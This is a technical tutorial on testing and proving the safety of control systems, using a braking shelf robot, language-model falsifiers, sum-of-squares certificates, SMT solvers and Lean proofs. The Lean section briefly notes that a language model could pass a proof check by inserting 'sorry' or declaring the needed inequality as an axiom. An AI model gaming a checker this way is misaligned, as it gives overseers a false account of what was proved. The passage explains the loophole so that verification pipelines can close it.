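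A tester who simulates 100 random starts misses the corner with probability 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about half the time. It takes 422 random starts to find a violation with 95% probability. These percentages assume that all starts are equally likely. If operators usually switch the robot on at 2.5 m while it is rolling at full speed, it will hit the half-metre line in far more than 0.7% of drives.

A search guided by the robustness ρ can find a counterexample here in three simulations. It starts in the middle, at d = 3 and v = 1.5, where ρ is +1.94. Reducing d to 2.5 lowers ρ to +1.44, and then raising v to 3 lowers it to −0.25, a violation.

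### How falsifiers choose the next test

Few real systems have such a smooth slope towards the violation. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main search methods, several of which appear in the tools that Khandait and colleagues describe.

| Method | How it chooses the next test | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random search | draws every test independently | rare violations |
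| Simulated annealing | changes the current test at random and mostly keeps changes that lower the robustness | flat stretches where no small change makes a difference |
| Bayesian optimization | fits a statistical model of the robustness and tests where it predicts low values or is very uncertain | complicated formulas whose robustness doesn't vary smoothly |
| Surrogate search | learns a fast imitation of the system, searches that, and repeats any violation on the original | violations that exist only in the imitation |
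| Motion planning | grows a tree of partial trajectories until one breaks the rule | "eventually" rules, which an unfinished trajectory can still satisfy |
| Automata learning | learns a finite network of states and checks the formula on it | behaviour between time steps |

Other ways to search for counterexamples include evolutionary search, which combines and mutates earlier tests; the cross-entropy method, which shifts its random draws towards inputs that scored low; and reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose inputs step by step.

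Most of these methods assume that the tester can set the inputs freely. That assumption holds for a throttle but not for a robot's camera images, which depend on where the robot has driven. Elimelech and colleagues instead vary the surroundings and let the simulator produce the images. They do this a little at a time, re-simulating only the part of the drive that each change affects. For the shelf robot, such a search could move the shelf, make the floor slippery or put a person in the aisle.

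Anyone can check a reported violation by rerunning the simulation, whatever method found it. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems like these, checks entries in its falsification category this way. The rerun must use exactly the same input values. Khandait and colleagues mention a throttle angle that had to stay below 61.2 degrees. One tool found violations at angles just under the limit, but the results file rounded the angle to 61.2 and the checker rejected the input as illegal.

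### A language model as the searcher

The methods in the table treat the inputs as numbers without meaning. A language model can use their names. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with a program called LLM-Falsifier. Each time, the prompt contains:

- the STL formula to violate
- the names and ranges of the inputs, and the names of the outputs in the formula
- up to ten of the latest tests, with their robustness and samples of the output signals
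- the critical time of each test, which is the moment that determined its robustness, and the output values at that moment

The model returns one new test, a simulator runs it, and a monitor calculates the robustness. These steps repeat until the robustness is negative or 100 simulations have run.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's previous edition, from which the benchmarks come. In the specification AT1, a car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle without braking brings the car to 120.2. GPT-5-mini broke AT1 with its first test in all ten trials. Uniform random search never broke it in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. To see why, suppose that six of the ten settings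 matter and each has to lie in the most extreme tenth of its range. Only one random input in a million would then break AT1.

LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 specifications, and it falsified six of them on the first simulation in every trial. It did badly on others. The following table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, after the comma, the average number of simulations in those trials. FReaK, a surrogate-based tool, had the best 2025 competition result on all seven specifications in the table.

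| Specification | LLM-Falsifier | Uniform random | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, car speed | 10, 1.0 | 0 | 10, 4.8 |
| AT51, shifts into first gear | 0 | 1, 923 | 10, 8.7 |
| AT54, shifts into fourth gear | 0 | 3, 932 | 10, 2.4 |
| NN, position of a levitating magnet | 1, 97 | 10, 38.6 | 10, 2.0 |
| NNβ, the same with another tolerance | 0 | 0 | 10, 30.9 |
| CC4, distance between two cars | 5, 58.6 | 0 | 10, 176.7 |
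| SC, pressure in a steam condenser | 0 | 0 | 10, 45.1 |

The limit of 100 simulations accounts for some of the failures. On AT51 and AT54, random search needed over 900 simulations on average, so it would probably have failed under that limit too. The limit doesn't explain the failure on NN, where random search needed only 38.6. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures on the gear specifications to the robustness value. Because a gear is a whole number, the robustness stays the same, at 0.5 for example, for many different inputs and doesn't show which way to change the input.

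They also measured how much the names help, using the smaller GPT-5-nano. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 simulations on average. With the formula and the names added, it succeeded in every trial, after an average of 1.4 simulations. But on CC5, another rule about following cars, the same additions cut its successes from ten to five. The names may have suggested a plausible strategy that didn't work.

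In the 2025 competition, engineers gave another tool, ATheNA, much the same hint about AT1 by setting it to prefer high throttle and low braking. ATheNA uses that preference to guide simulated annealing, but it still never found a violation of AT1 in the 2026 results. The preference makes extreme inputs more likely, whereas the language model can directly set every throttle value to 100.

A similar tool, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 competition with GPT-5 and a limit of 1,500 simulations. It also falsified AT1 on the first simulation in every trial. On AT54 it needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 47.9 for random search. On CC5 it succeeded in seven of ten trials, while random search succeeded in all ten. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. However, a larger model does not always search better. The small open model gpt-oss-20b falsified AT54 once, after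 four simulations, while GPT-5-mini never did.

### When a search finds nothing

A finding of "no counterexample found" is therefore incomplete without the method, the number of simulations and the kinds of input allowed. AT1 would have looked safe after 15,000 random simulations, and AT54 after 1,000 simulations by a language model.

The shape of the inputs can matter as much as the search method. Random search found a violation of AT51 in one trial out of ten when the throttle and brake varied smoothly between settings. When the inputs jumped from one setting to the next, as the competition's other set of rules requires, it found a violation in all ten trials, after an average of 20.5 simulations. Someone who tested only smooth inputs would have concluded that the gearbox was nearly faultless.

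Some tools attach a probability to their result. Part-X divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of the robustness in each, and estimates what share of the space violates the formula. This estimate can miss a violating region if the region is too small. For CC4 with freely chosen inputs, Part-X's lower and upper 95% bounds were both zero, yet FReaK had found a violation in every trial. The bounds were also zero for CCx, even though Part-X itself had found a violation in nine out of ten trials.

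The limit of 3/n from the start of this section needs no such statistical model, but it holds only for independent random tests. It does not apply to 100 tests chosen by a language model, because many of them may test the same idea. It makes sense to run both a guided search to find violations and a separate random sample to put an upper limit on how common the remaining ones are.

### Should the same model write and attack a specification?

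Using the same language model to write a formula or barrier and then look for its flaws is convenient. The best evidence on whether this works comes from ordinary software. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models, choosing faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote before any code caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

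*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only 2.98% of the tests models wrote after seeing buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many did the opposite, treating the bug as correct behaviour. Reasoning models wrote more of these misguided tests than other models did.

Falsification removes part of this problem. A software test includes the expected answer, which the model can get wrong, but in LLM-Falsifier the simulator and the monitor determine whether a test violates the formula. The model can go wrong only in choosing which cases to test. For example, if it left speed out of h1, it may test h1 only with the robot standing still at various distances, and h1 would pass all of those tests.

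A wrong formula is more serious, because the monitor evaluates every drive against it. If the formula is mistakenly written as F[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5), with F in place of G, every trajectory from the closer start set has a robustness of at least +2, including one that hits the glass, so no falsifier can find a violation.

To catch this, someone has to write tests from the instruction without looking at the formula. For example, one test could be a drive that ends in the glass, labelled "forbidden". The formula accepts it, which exposes the error. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM generated Test Cases* supports this approach, though for simple descriptions of data and their relationships, written in the language Alloy. GPT-5 wrote examples that each requirement should allow or forbid, and these exposed many mistakes in specifications written by people.

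The software results suggest that the order of work matters even with a single model. The model can first list the dangerous situations in a conversation that contains only the instruction and the description of the robot, and a program can then test every later candidate against that list. A different model may add situations that the first one missed. Random and numerical searches are also useful because they don't rely on a language model to predict where the danger lies.

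## Proving a polynomial candidate with sums of squares

A program can test only finitely many states, which leaves infinitely many unchecked. If the candidate, the equations of motion and the sets are all described by polynomials, an algebraic method can cover every state at once. It rewrites the expression in each condition as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 becomes (x − 1)² + 1.

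A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals q1² + q2² + …, where each q is a polynomial. Given the squares, anyone can check this by multiplying them out. Finding the squares is harder, and programs use a numerical solver for it.

### Turning the search for squares into a search for a matrix

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, work through this example:

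p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴

Each term is a product of two of the monomials x², y² and xy. With z = (x², y², xy), one can therefore write p as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of numbers, known as a Gram matrix. Comparing coefficients fixes all but one degree of freedom. The term x²y² arises both from x² times y² and from xy times itself, which leaves a free number t. The rows of Q are

- (2, −t, 1)
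- (−t, 5, 0)
- (1, 0, 2t − 1)

The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some t makes Q positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀQw is at least 0 for every vector w. With t = −1 this fails, because the last entry is −3 and w = (0, 0, 1) gives −3. Any t between about 0.77 and 3 works. At t = 3, factoring Q gives

p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²

The search for a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite program. The problem is convex because the average of any two solutions is also a solution. Solvers for convex problems can improve a candidate step by step without getting stuck at a point that is only locally best. The polynomial may also contain unknown coefficients, as long as they appear linearly, and the solver finds them along with Q.

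### Restricting an inequality to a set

A barrier condition has to hold only on a certain set, such as the states where a polynomial g is at least 0. To prove that p ≥ 0 on this set, it is enough to find a sum of squares σ, called a multiplier, for which p − σg is also a sum of squares. Then p ≥ σg everywhere, and since σg ≥ 0 on the set, p ≥ 0 there too. p can still be negative outside the set, where σg can be negative. If several polynomials describe the set, each gets its own multiplier.

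Let g_I, g_U and g_D describe the initial set, the unsafe set and the domain. In the sign convention of the shelf example, Ren and Zhao require the following three expressions to be sums of squares:

- **Start:** h − σ_I·g_I
- **Unsafe:** −h − σ_U·g_U − ε
- **Motion:** (rate of change of h) − λ·h − σ_D·g_D − ε

Here ε is a small positive number chosen in advance. The multiplier λ can be any polynomial, positive or negative, because λ·h is zero where h = 0. The motion condition therefore requires h to increase at a rate of at least ε on the boundary.

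This is stricter than necessary. Without ε, the motion condition still requires h to change at a rate of at least λ·h throughout the domain. This keeps h from becoming negative, since h multiplied by a suitable positive factor never falls. It also excludes the misleading function h = x³ from the first section, whose rate −3x² drops below λx³ near 0 for any polynomial λ. For h3 = d − 0.5 − v²/3, the robot parked at exactly 0.5 m makes the check fail with ε, but the check can succeed without ε.

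Putinar's theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist if p is strictly positive on the set and the constraints are archimedean, which roughly means that the set can be proved bounded from the constraints. An engineer can usually meet the second requirement by adding a constraint such as R² − d² − v² ≥ 0 with a large R. The original shelf problem meets neither requirement. Its initial set, d ≥ 4, has no upper limit, and under full braking h3 rises at the rate v/3, which is 0 when the robot stands still. Multipliers may still exist in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Even when it does, they may not be simple. Ren and Zhao mention that the known bound on their degree is exponential, so in practice programs set a limit on the degree, which may be too low.

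### Proving h3 on paper

The shelf problem is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the robot starts at least 2.9 m from the glass, at a speed between 0 and 2.2 m/s, and brakes fully.

For the unsafe condition,

−h3 = (0.5 − d) + v²/3

In the unsafe set 0.5 − d is positive, and v²/3 is a square. So h3 is negative there, and the multiplier is 1. (A solver can't handle the strict inequality d < 0.5, so an engineer might enter d ≤ 0.49. Then −h3 is (0.49 − d) + v²/3 + 0.01, which leaves room for an ε of 0.01.)

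For the start condition,

h3 = (d − 2.9) + (4.84 − v²)/3 + 0.787

with the last number rounded. Since 4.84 is 2.2², both brackets are at least 0 on the start set. The multipliers are 1 and 1/3, and the remaining 0.787 is a positive constant, which is itself a square. For the original start set, with d ≥ 4 and v ≤ 3, the corresponding expression is (d − 4) + (9 − v²)/3 + 0.5.

For the motion condition, the rate of change is v/3. The robot doesn't reverse, so v is at least 0. Applying the multiplier 1/3 to that constraint leaves a remainder of exactly 0. This condition needs no λ or ε.

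These three identities prove that the braking robot never comes closer than 0.5 m. A reader can check the proof by multiplying out the brackets.

The function h1 = d − 0.5 passes the start and unsafe conditions just as easily. For the motion condition, the solver would have to make

−v − λ(d − 0.5) − σ_D·g_D

a sum of squares. At d = 0.5 and v = 1, the λ term is 0 and the multiplier term can only lower the total, so the expression is at most −1. No sum of squares equals −1, and therefore no λ or multiplier of any degree can rescue h1.

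### Why a complete proposal makes the problem easier

Without a proposal, the solver has to find h and λ together. If h = d − 0.5 − c·v² and λ is a constant l, then λ·h contains the term l·c·v², in which the unknowns l and c are multiplied together. Such problems are called bilinear and are generally not convex. For example, the pairs (l, c) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have a product of 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of about 1.56. A solver that moves between two solutions can therefore pass through points that are not solutions. Ren and Zhao note that bilinear problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

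An unknown controller adds more products. If the robot brakes at an unknown constant rate k, h changes at the rate −v + 2c·k·v.

If a language model proposes the whole barrier, and a controller if the system needs one, c and k are fixed numbers. The remaining unknowns are λ and the multipliers, which enter linearly, so the check is a semidefinite program. Ren and Zhao's software solves one semidefinite program for each condition, which was faster than the joint search with PENBMI.

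The disadvantage is that the solver can no longer adjust the barrier. Suppose the language model writes d − 0.5 − 0.249v². The true stopping distance is 0.25v², so the coefficient is off by less than half a percent. But under full braking the barrier's value changes at the rate −0.004v, which is negative for a moving robot, so the check fails. The solver reports only that it found no solution and doesn't indicate that 0.249 should be 0.25.

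A program can recover from this by swapping what it fixes. It keeps the form of the proposal, makes c unknown again and sets λ to 0. With the original start set, the conditions on c become

4c − 1 ≥ 0 and 3.5 − 9c ≥ 0

Both are linear, and any c from 0.25 to about 0.39 satisfies them. The language model then only has to get the form right, and the solver supplies the coefficients.

Engineers fixed λ long before language models. In *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) explain that Prajna and Jadbabaie's convex condition sets λ to 0 and a later one sets it to a constant. These choices keep the problem convex but exclude some valid barriers. Dai and colleagues replaced λ·B with a quadratic function of B and also let two functions form a barrier together. In three examples they found barriers of degrees 6, 4 and 2, where the constant-λ method had needed degrees 8,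 6 and 4. The quadratic term multiplies unknowns together again, so their program solves a series of convex problems, in each replacing one factor with its value from the previous round.

### When the solver finds no proof

A condition can be true even though the solver finds no squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial:

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M isn't a sum of squares. Given the terms in M, the polynomials being squared could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The only product of two of these that gives x²y² is xy times itself, so the coefficient of x²y² in a sum of squares can't be negative, whereas in M it is −3.

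A different certificate does exist:

(x² + y²)²·M = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)²

The right-hand side expands into a sum of squares, which proves M ≥ 0 away from the origin. At the origin, M is 1. Kaltofen, Li and colleagues apply this idea more generally in *Exact certification in global polynomial optimization via sums-of-squares of rational functions*, writing a nonnegative polynomial as a ratio of two sums of squares. *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) also covers certificates for polynomials that are not themselves sums of squares.

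A limit on the multipliers' degree can cause a failure even in a very simple problem. Consider the candidate

h = d − 0.5 − v²/4 − v⁴/80

Under full braking, the candidate changes at the rate v³/10, which is at least 0 because v is at least 0. If the program sets λ to 0 and allows only a constant multiplier σ, then v³/10 − σ·v must be a sum of squares. This is impossible because a polynomial of odd degree becomes negative in one direction. With the multiplier v²/10, the remainder is 0, which completes the proof.

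Ren and Zhao fixed the degree of their multipliers at 2, so some of the candidates that failed their check may be valid. Cao and colleagues would call such a candidate "unresolved". Rejecting it requires a state that breaks a condition, such as d = 0.5 and v = 1 for h1.

### When the proof is only approximate

Solvers calculate with a limited number of digits. Martin-Dorel and Roux explain that most solvers start with a positive semidefinite matrix that doesn't satisfy the equations, then adjust it until the errors are small, typically around 10⁻⁸. The resulting matrix proves a statement about a polynomial very close to the intended one, and the intended statement is often, but not always, true as well.

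Dai and colleagues found a false barrier in one of their examples. The SOSTOOLS software reported complete success, with a feasibility ratio of 1.0000 and no numerical errors, but when they plotted the result, some trajectories crossed the supposed barrier towards the unsafe set. Roux (2025) shows in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* that a polynomial published as an invariant of a short program is not one. The polynomial, which has degree 6 and 28 coefficients, was supposed never to become negative while the program runs. Ren and Zhao use the solver MOSEK and describe no exact recheck, though the ε in two of their conditions leaves some room for small errors.

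**Rounding to fractions.** Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, turn the solver's matrix into an exact proof in three steps:

1. Round each entry to a nearby fraction.
2. Correct the entries so that the matrix reproduces the polynomial exactly.
3. Check in exact arithmetic that the corrected matrix is positive semidefinite.

Suppose a solver returns −1.9998 for −t and 3.0001 for 2t − 1 in the matrix Q above. The first value appears twice in Q and the second once, so the coefficient of x²y² is 3.0001 − 2·1.9998 = −0.9995 instead of −1. Subtracting a third of the 0.0005 error from each of the three entries makes the coefficient exactly −1.

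Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, which measures how far it is from losing positive semidefiniteness. If τ is the rounding error and δ the matrix's distance from satisfying the equations, Peyrl and Parrilo prove that the procedure works whenever

τ² + δ² ≤ m²

If m is positive, using more digits will eventually make τ and δ small enough. But if the polynomial is 0 at a point where z is nonzero, none of its Gram matrices has a positive m, so this guarantee does not apply.

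The shelf proof has this problem because the multiplier in its motion condition must be exactly 1/3. If the solver returns 0.33333333, the remainder is about 0.0000000033·v, which is negative for negative v and so isn't a sum of squares. Rounding to 1/3 fixes it here, but in a larger problem the right fractions may be much harder to guess. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (Monniaux, 2009) shows that translating polynomial inequalities into semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems that numerical methods have trouble solving.

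**Allowing for the error.** Martin-Dorel and Roux keep the approximate matrix. If it has s rows and no coefficient of the polynomial is off by more than δ, they check whether

Q − s·δ·I

is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. If it is, the error can't invalidate the proof. The check itself uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with a proven bound on the rounding errors, and takes little time compared with the solver. In the example above, the matrix with t = 3 fails because its smallest eigenvalue is 0. The matrix with t = 2 has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.65 and passes easily. Roux therefore recommends asking the solver for a matrix with a margin from the beginning. This method can't prove inequalities that hold with no room to spare, such as v/3 ≥ 0 for the parked robot.

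Dai and colleagues check the solver's barrier symbolically by testing the inequalities again with exact algebra. Their tool usually takes a few seconds for polynomials up to degree 6 with fewer than five variables. In the worst case, the time for this check grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) mentions solving the semidefinite program itself with infinite precision, but that works only for small problems.

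**Searching for the barrier and its proof together.** A symbolic check run after the solver has finished may reject the barrier or run out of time. In *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Panja and Platzer (2025) therefore search for the barrier and an algebraic witness of its validity in one program.

Suppose somebody claims that the expression P in the start condition is negative at some state. Then there would be a number s with −P·s² = 1, or

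1 + s²·P = 0

If P is a sum of squares, the left-hand side is at least 1, so no such state exists. The expression 1 + s²·P is the witness. More generally, by the Real Nullstellensatz, polynomial equations have no common real solution exactly when one can combine them into an expression of the form 1 plus a sum of squares.

The name "correct by construction" needs some qualification. The program still uses a numerical solver, so Panja and Platzer round the witness matrix to fractions and check again that it is positive semidefinite. Of the three equations they print, only the one for the start condition expresses a violation, so the witness rules out violations on the initial set. The other two express the unsafe and motion conditions themselves, which need their own exact proofs.

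### Errors in the polynomials themselves

An exact proof is worthless if the polynomials describe the wrong set. Ren and Zhao's paper contains an instructive slip. For a variable x between min and max, it prints the constraint

(x − min)(x − max) ≥ 0

This inequality holds outside the interval instead of inside it. It should be (x − min)(max − x) ≥ 0. Their software presumably has the right sign, because it accepted barriers for 61% of the test systems. With the wrong sign for both the initial and unsafe sets, the two sets would overlap wherever all the coordinates are very large, and no function could satisfy both conditions.

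In other cases, turning a set inside out could make an invalid barrier pass. For the shelf robot, consider

h = d − 0.5 − v³/18

This h has the right signs on the original initial set and the unsafe set. Under full braking it changes at the rate v(v − 3)/3, so it falls at every speed between 0 and 3 m/s. But if someone enters the speed range as v(v − 3) ≥ 0, the multiplier 1/3 leaves a remainder of 0 and the motion condition passes. The proof is valid, but only for speeds of 0 or below and 3 m/s or above. At d = 2 and v = 3, h is 0, which counts as safe, but a robot that brakes from there hits the glass, as calculated earlier.

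Evaluating each constraint at the middle of its interval catches this mistake. At v = 1.5, v(v − 3) is −2.25, but it should be positive.

Sines and exponentials need more work, because the method accepts only polynomials. One way is to write

sin(x) = x − x³/6 + r

and treat the error r as an extra variable. For x between −2 and 2, r is never larger than 0.27 in magnitude. If the conditions hold for every r in that range, they hold for the real sine. Martin-Dorel and Roux describe proof tools that bound functions such as cosine and arctangent with Taylor polynomials in a similar way.

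For a robot's heading θ, one can instead introduce s = sin θ and c = cos θ as state variables. If the robot turns at speed ω, then s changes at rate cω, c changes at rate −sω, and s² + c² = 1. These equations are exact and contain only polynomials. If θ also appears by itself, they don't fully describe how it is related to s and c. A proof would still be sound because it covers every real state, but it would also have to cover some impossible ones, which may make it harder to find.

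### How quickly the matrix grows

For a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, the vector z can contain every monomial up to degree k. Their number, which is also the number of rows in Q, is

(n + k)! / (n!·k!)

For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, the symmetric matrix has 6 rows. For degree 20 in eight variables, it has 43,758 rows and about 957 million different entries. The documentation of the modelling tool YALMIP, in *Pre- and post-processing sum-of-squares programs*, warns that these problems are often huge and numerically ill-conditioned.

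Most polynomials don't need all the monomials. Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, give the example

4x⁴ + 12x²y² + 9y⁴ + 1 = (2x² + 3y²)² + 1

The full list for this polynomial has six monomials, but 1, x² and y² are enough. The Newton polytope, a standard geometric method, uses the polynomial's exponents to exclude monomials that can't occur in the squares. Here it leaves four monomials, including xy, which isn't needed.

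Pelleriti and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict a short list of monomials. They created over 100 million training examples by first choosing the monomials and a positive semidefinite matrix, then multiplying them out to get the polynomial. A program adds monomials to the predicted list until every term of the polynomial is a product of two on the list, then runs the solver. If the solver fails, the program tries longer lists and finally every monomial that the Newton polytope method allows. A bad prediction therefore makes the method slower but no less able to find a proof.

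The following averages are for one family of their synthetic test polynomials:

| Variables, degree | All monomials | Newton polytope | Predicted list | Time with Newton polytope | Time with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 35 | 21 | 19 | 0.28 s | 0.4 s |
| 6, 12 | 924 | 48 | 33 | 2.44 s | 1.01 s |
| 8, 20 | 43,758 | 32 | 38 | 309.4 s | 3.4 s |
| 6, 20 | 8,008 | 236 | 89 | 1,629.6 s | 18.3 s |

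(For the last row, the paper gives 26,334 monomials in the full list, but the formula gives 8,008.)

The prediction slows down the smallest problems slightly and speeds up the large ones by a factor of about 90. With eight variables, the predicted list is longer than the Newton polytope's, and most of the time saved comes from not computing the polytope. In other families of problems the speedup reached almost 300, and a 100-variable problem took 18.3 seconds, while three other tools ran out of memory or time on it.

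Typical barrier checks are much smaller. In Ren and Zhao's three-variable example, the barrier is quadratic and the equations of motion are cubic, so the motion condition has degree 4 and its main matrix has only 10 rows. Prediction would save nothing at that size. It might help with high-degree barriers for systems with many variables, but the method would have to be adapted first, because Pelleriti and colleagues' transformer requires a finished polynomial as input and a barrier condition contains unknown multipliers.

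The savings also depend on the polynomial being a sum of squares. If it isn't, the program tries one list after another and still has to solve the largest problem. This is another reason to screen candidates by sampling first.

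## Settling harder obligations with SMT solvers and machine-checked proof

The sum-of-squares method can't handle a sine directly, and it can fail to prove a true polynomial inequality, such as Motzkin's. SMT solvers and proof assistants can settle obligations like these. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution, and a proof assistant checks a written proof step by step. LLM2Cert, which Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, uses both and has a language model write the proofs.

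### Asking for a counterexample

A proof obligation has the form "at every state where P holds, Q holds too". SMT solvers search for solutions, so the checking program gives them the negation, that there is a state where P holds and Q does not. If no such state exists, the obligation is true.

For h1 = d − 0.5, the strict motion condition requires h1 to be rising wherever it equals 0. Its rate of change is −v, so the query is

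d − 0.5 = 0 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 3 and −v ≤ 0

One solution is d = 0.5 and v = 1, which is a counterexample. For h3 under full braking, the version of the condition that forbids any decrease gives the query

0 ≤ v ≤ 3 and v/3 < 0

This has no solution, so h3 passes. A solver can give four answers:

| Answer | What the solver found | What follows for the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | the query has no solution | it is true |
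| sat | a state that solves the query | it is false, and the state is a counterexample |
| delta-sat | a solution to a slightly weakened query | nothing yet |
| timeout | no answer within the time limit | nothing |

Control barrier functions lead to harder queries. A counterexample is a state at which every allowed input fails, so the query has a "for all" nested inside its "there is". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) gives methods for such queries. Cao and colleagues avoid them by fixing the controller along with the certificate, as BarrierBench does.

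### What delta-sat means

Queries built only from polynomials are decidable in principle, but no algorithm can decide every query that may contain a sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid this problem by slightly relaxing what the solver must show. They choose a small number δ and rewrite the query as equations of the form f = 0. The solver then has to show either that the query has no solution or that it has one after each equation is relaxed to |f| ≤ δ.

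This problem is decidable even with sines and exponentials, provided that every variable has finite bounds. The proof lays a grid over the bounded region, fine enough that no function in the query changes by more than δ/4 between a state and the nearest grid point. If some grid point comes close to solving the query, the relaxed query has a solution. If none does, the original has no solution. Without bounds, the grid would need infinitely many points. (The solver dReal, which grew out of this theory, doesn't evaluate a grid. It starts from a box containing all the states, discards parts that cannot contain a solution, and splits what is left.)

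The solver can give an inconclusive answer when an obligation holds with no margin. Relaxing the query for h3 turns v/3 < 0 into v/3 < δ, which v = 0 satisfies for every δ > 0. The definition then allows the solver to return either unsat or delta-sat. The query for h1 can also produce delta-sat, so this answer doesn't distinguish a valid function from an invalid one. The checking program can substitute the values the solver returns into the exact query. If they satisfy it, they are a real counterexample. If they don't, the question stays open.

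By contrast, h3 is at least 0.5 on the original initial set. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed query still has no solution there, so dReal must return unsat once d has an upper bound.

Gao and colleagues argue that a delta-sat result is informative in practice, because a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. This argument is convincing when the query describes the system's trajectories, but less so when it checks a certificate, because δ then relaxes an inequality about the proposed function. For example, the braking robot stops well clear of the glass, at least 1.75 m away, but the motion condition for h3 has no margin.

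### Which solver can take which query

LLM2Cert uses four solvers:

| Solver | Polynomials | Sines and cosines | Unbounded domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | yes | no | yes |
| Yices | yes | no | yes |
| cvc5 | yes | yes | yes |
| dReal | yes, up to δ | yes, up to δ | no |

"Yes" means only that the solver accepts the query. cvc5's *Theory Reference* lists sines, cosines, tangents, exponentials and square roots among the functions it supports, but no algorithm can decide every query that uses these functions, so cvc5 may never finish.

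An unsat answer can also be wrong because a bug made the solver overlook a solution. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can guard against this by writing out a logical proof of its answer for a separate program to check. LLM2Cert accepts a solver's unsat answer without such a proof.

### Shortcuts that change what the proof covers

Tools often alter an obligation slightly so that a solver can finish. BarrierBench, for example, replaces a sine or cosine with a Taylor polynomial, and some tools count delta-sat as a success.

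A Lyapunov function V is the standard certificate that a system settles at a rest point, usually placed at the origin. V is 0 at the origin, and everywhere else it is positive and decreases along the system's trajectories. Close to the origin, both V and its rate of change are almost 0, so a numerical solver can't reliably check their signs. Many tools therefore exclude a small ball around the origin and check only the rest of the region.

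The check then proves nothing about behaviour inside the ball. Suppose x changes at the rate 0.00005x − x³ and V = x². The rate of change of V is −2x²(x² − 0.00005), which is negative wherever |x| is above about 0.0071. A check that leaves out |x| < 0.01 succeeds, but the origin isn't stable, because a state that starts slightly away from it drifts further and settles about 0.0071 from it. If x is in metres, the error is about 7 mm, which may not matter. The claim "this system settles at the origin" is still false, and the size of the ball limits how large such an error can be.

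### Writing a proof in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant: a language for stating theorems and writing their proofs, with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. The motion condition for h3 looks like this in Lean:

theorem rate_h3 (v : ℝ) (hv : 0 ≤ v) : 0 ≤ v / 3 := by linarith

Everything before ":=" is the statement that for any real number v, if v is at least 0, so is v/3. The rest is the proof, a single command called linarith that searches for a way to combine the known linear inequalities into the required one. The missing margin makes no difference because Lean works with exact statements, not rounded numbers.

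Lean does not search for counterexamples, and someone has to find the proof. That used to take an expert, but a language model can now often do it. An incorrect proof does no harm as long as the kernel rejects it, but two loopholes must be closed. Lean accepts a theorem that contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, with only a warning. A model could also declare the inequality it needs as an axiom and then cite it.

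### How LLM2Cert works

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on DynaCertBench, their own benchmark of 105 systems. They took 80 from earlier papers, a textbook and BarrierBench, made 11 by altering some of those, and designed 14 new ones with five to ten variables. For 54 systems the task is to prove safety, for 13 to find a set that the system never leaves, for 26 to prove stability, and for 12 to prove that every trajectory starting in a given region leads to the rest point. Where an earlier paper excluded a ball around the origin, DynaCertBench includes it.

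The program goes through these steps, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model throughout:

1. The model proposes a certificate, and a controller if the system has inputs.
2. The program generates the list of obligations from the original problem and freezes it together with the candidate.
3. It tests the obligations at 5,000 sample points. A violation sends the model back to step 1.
4. It sends each polynomial obligation to the SMT solvers. For most others, the model chooses between the solvers and Lean. Obligations that no solver can express go directly to Lean. One example is the requirement that V grow without limit in every direction.
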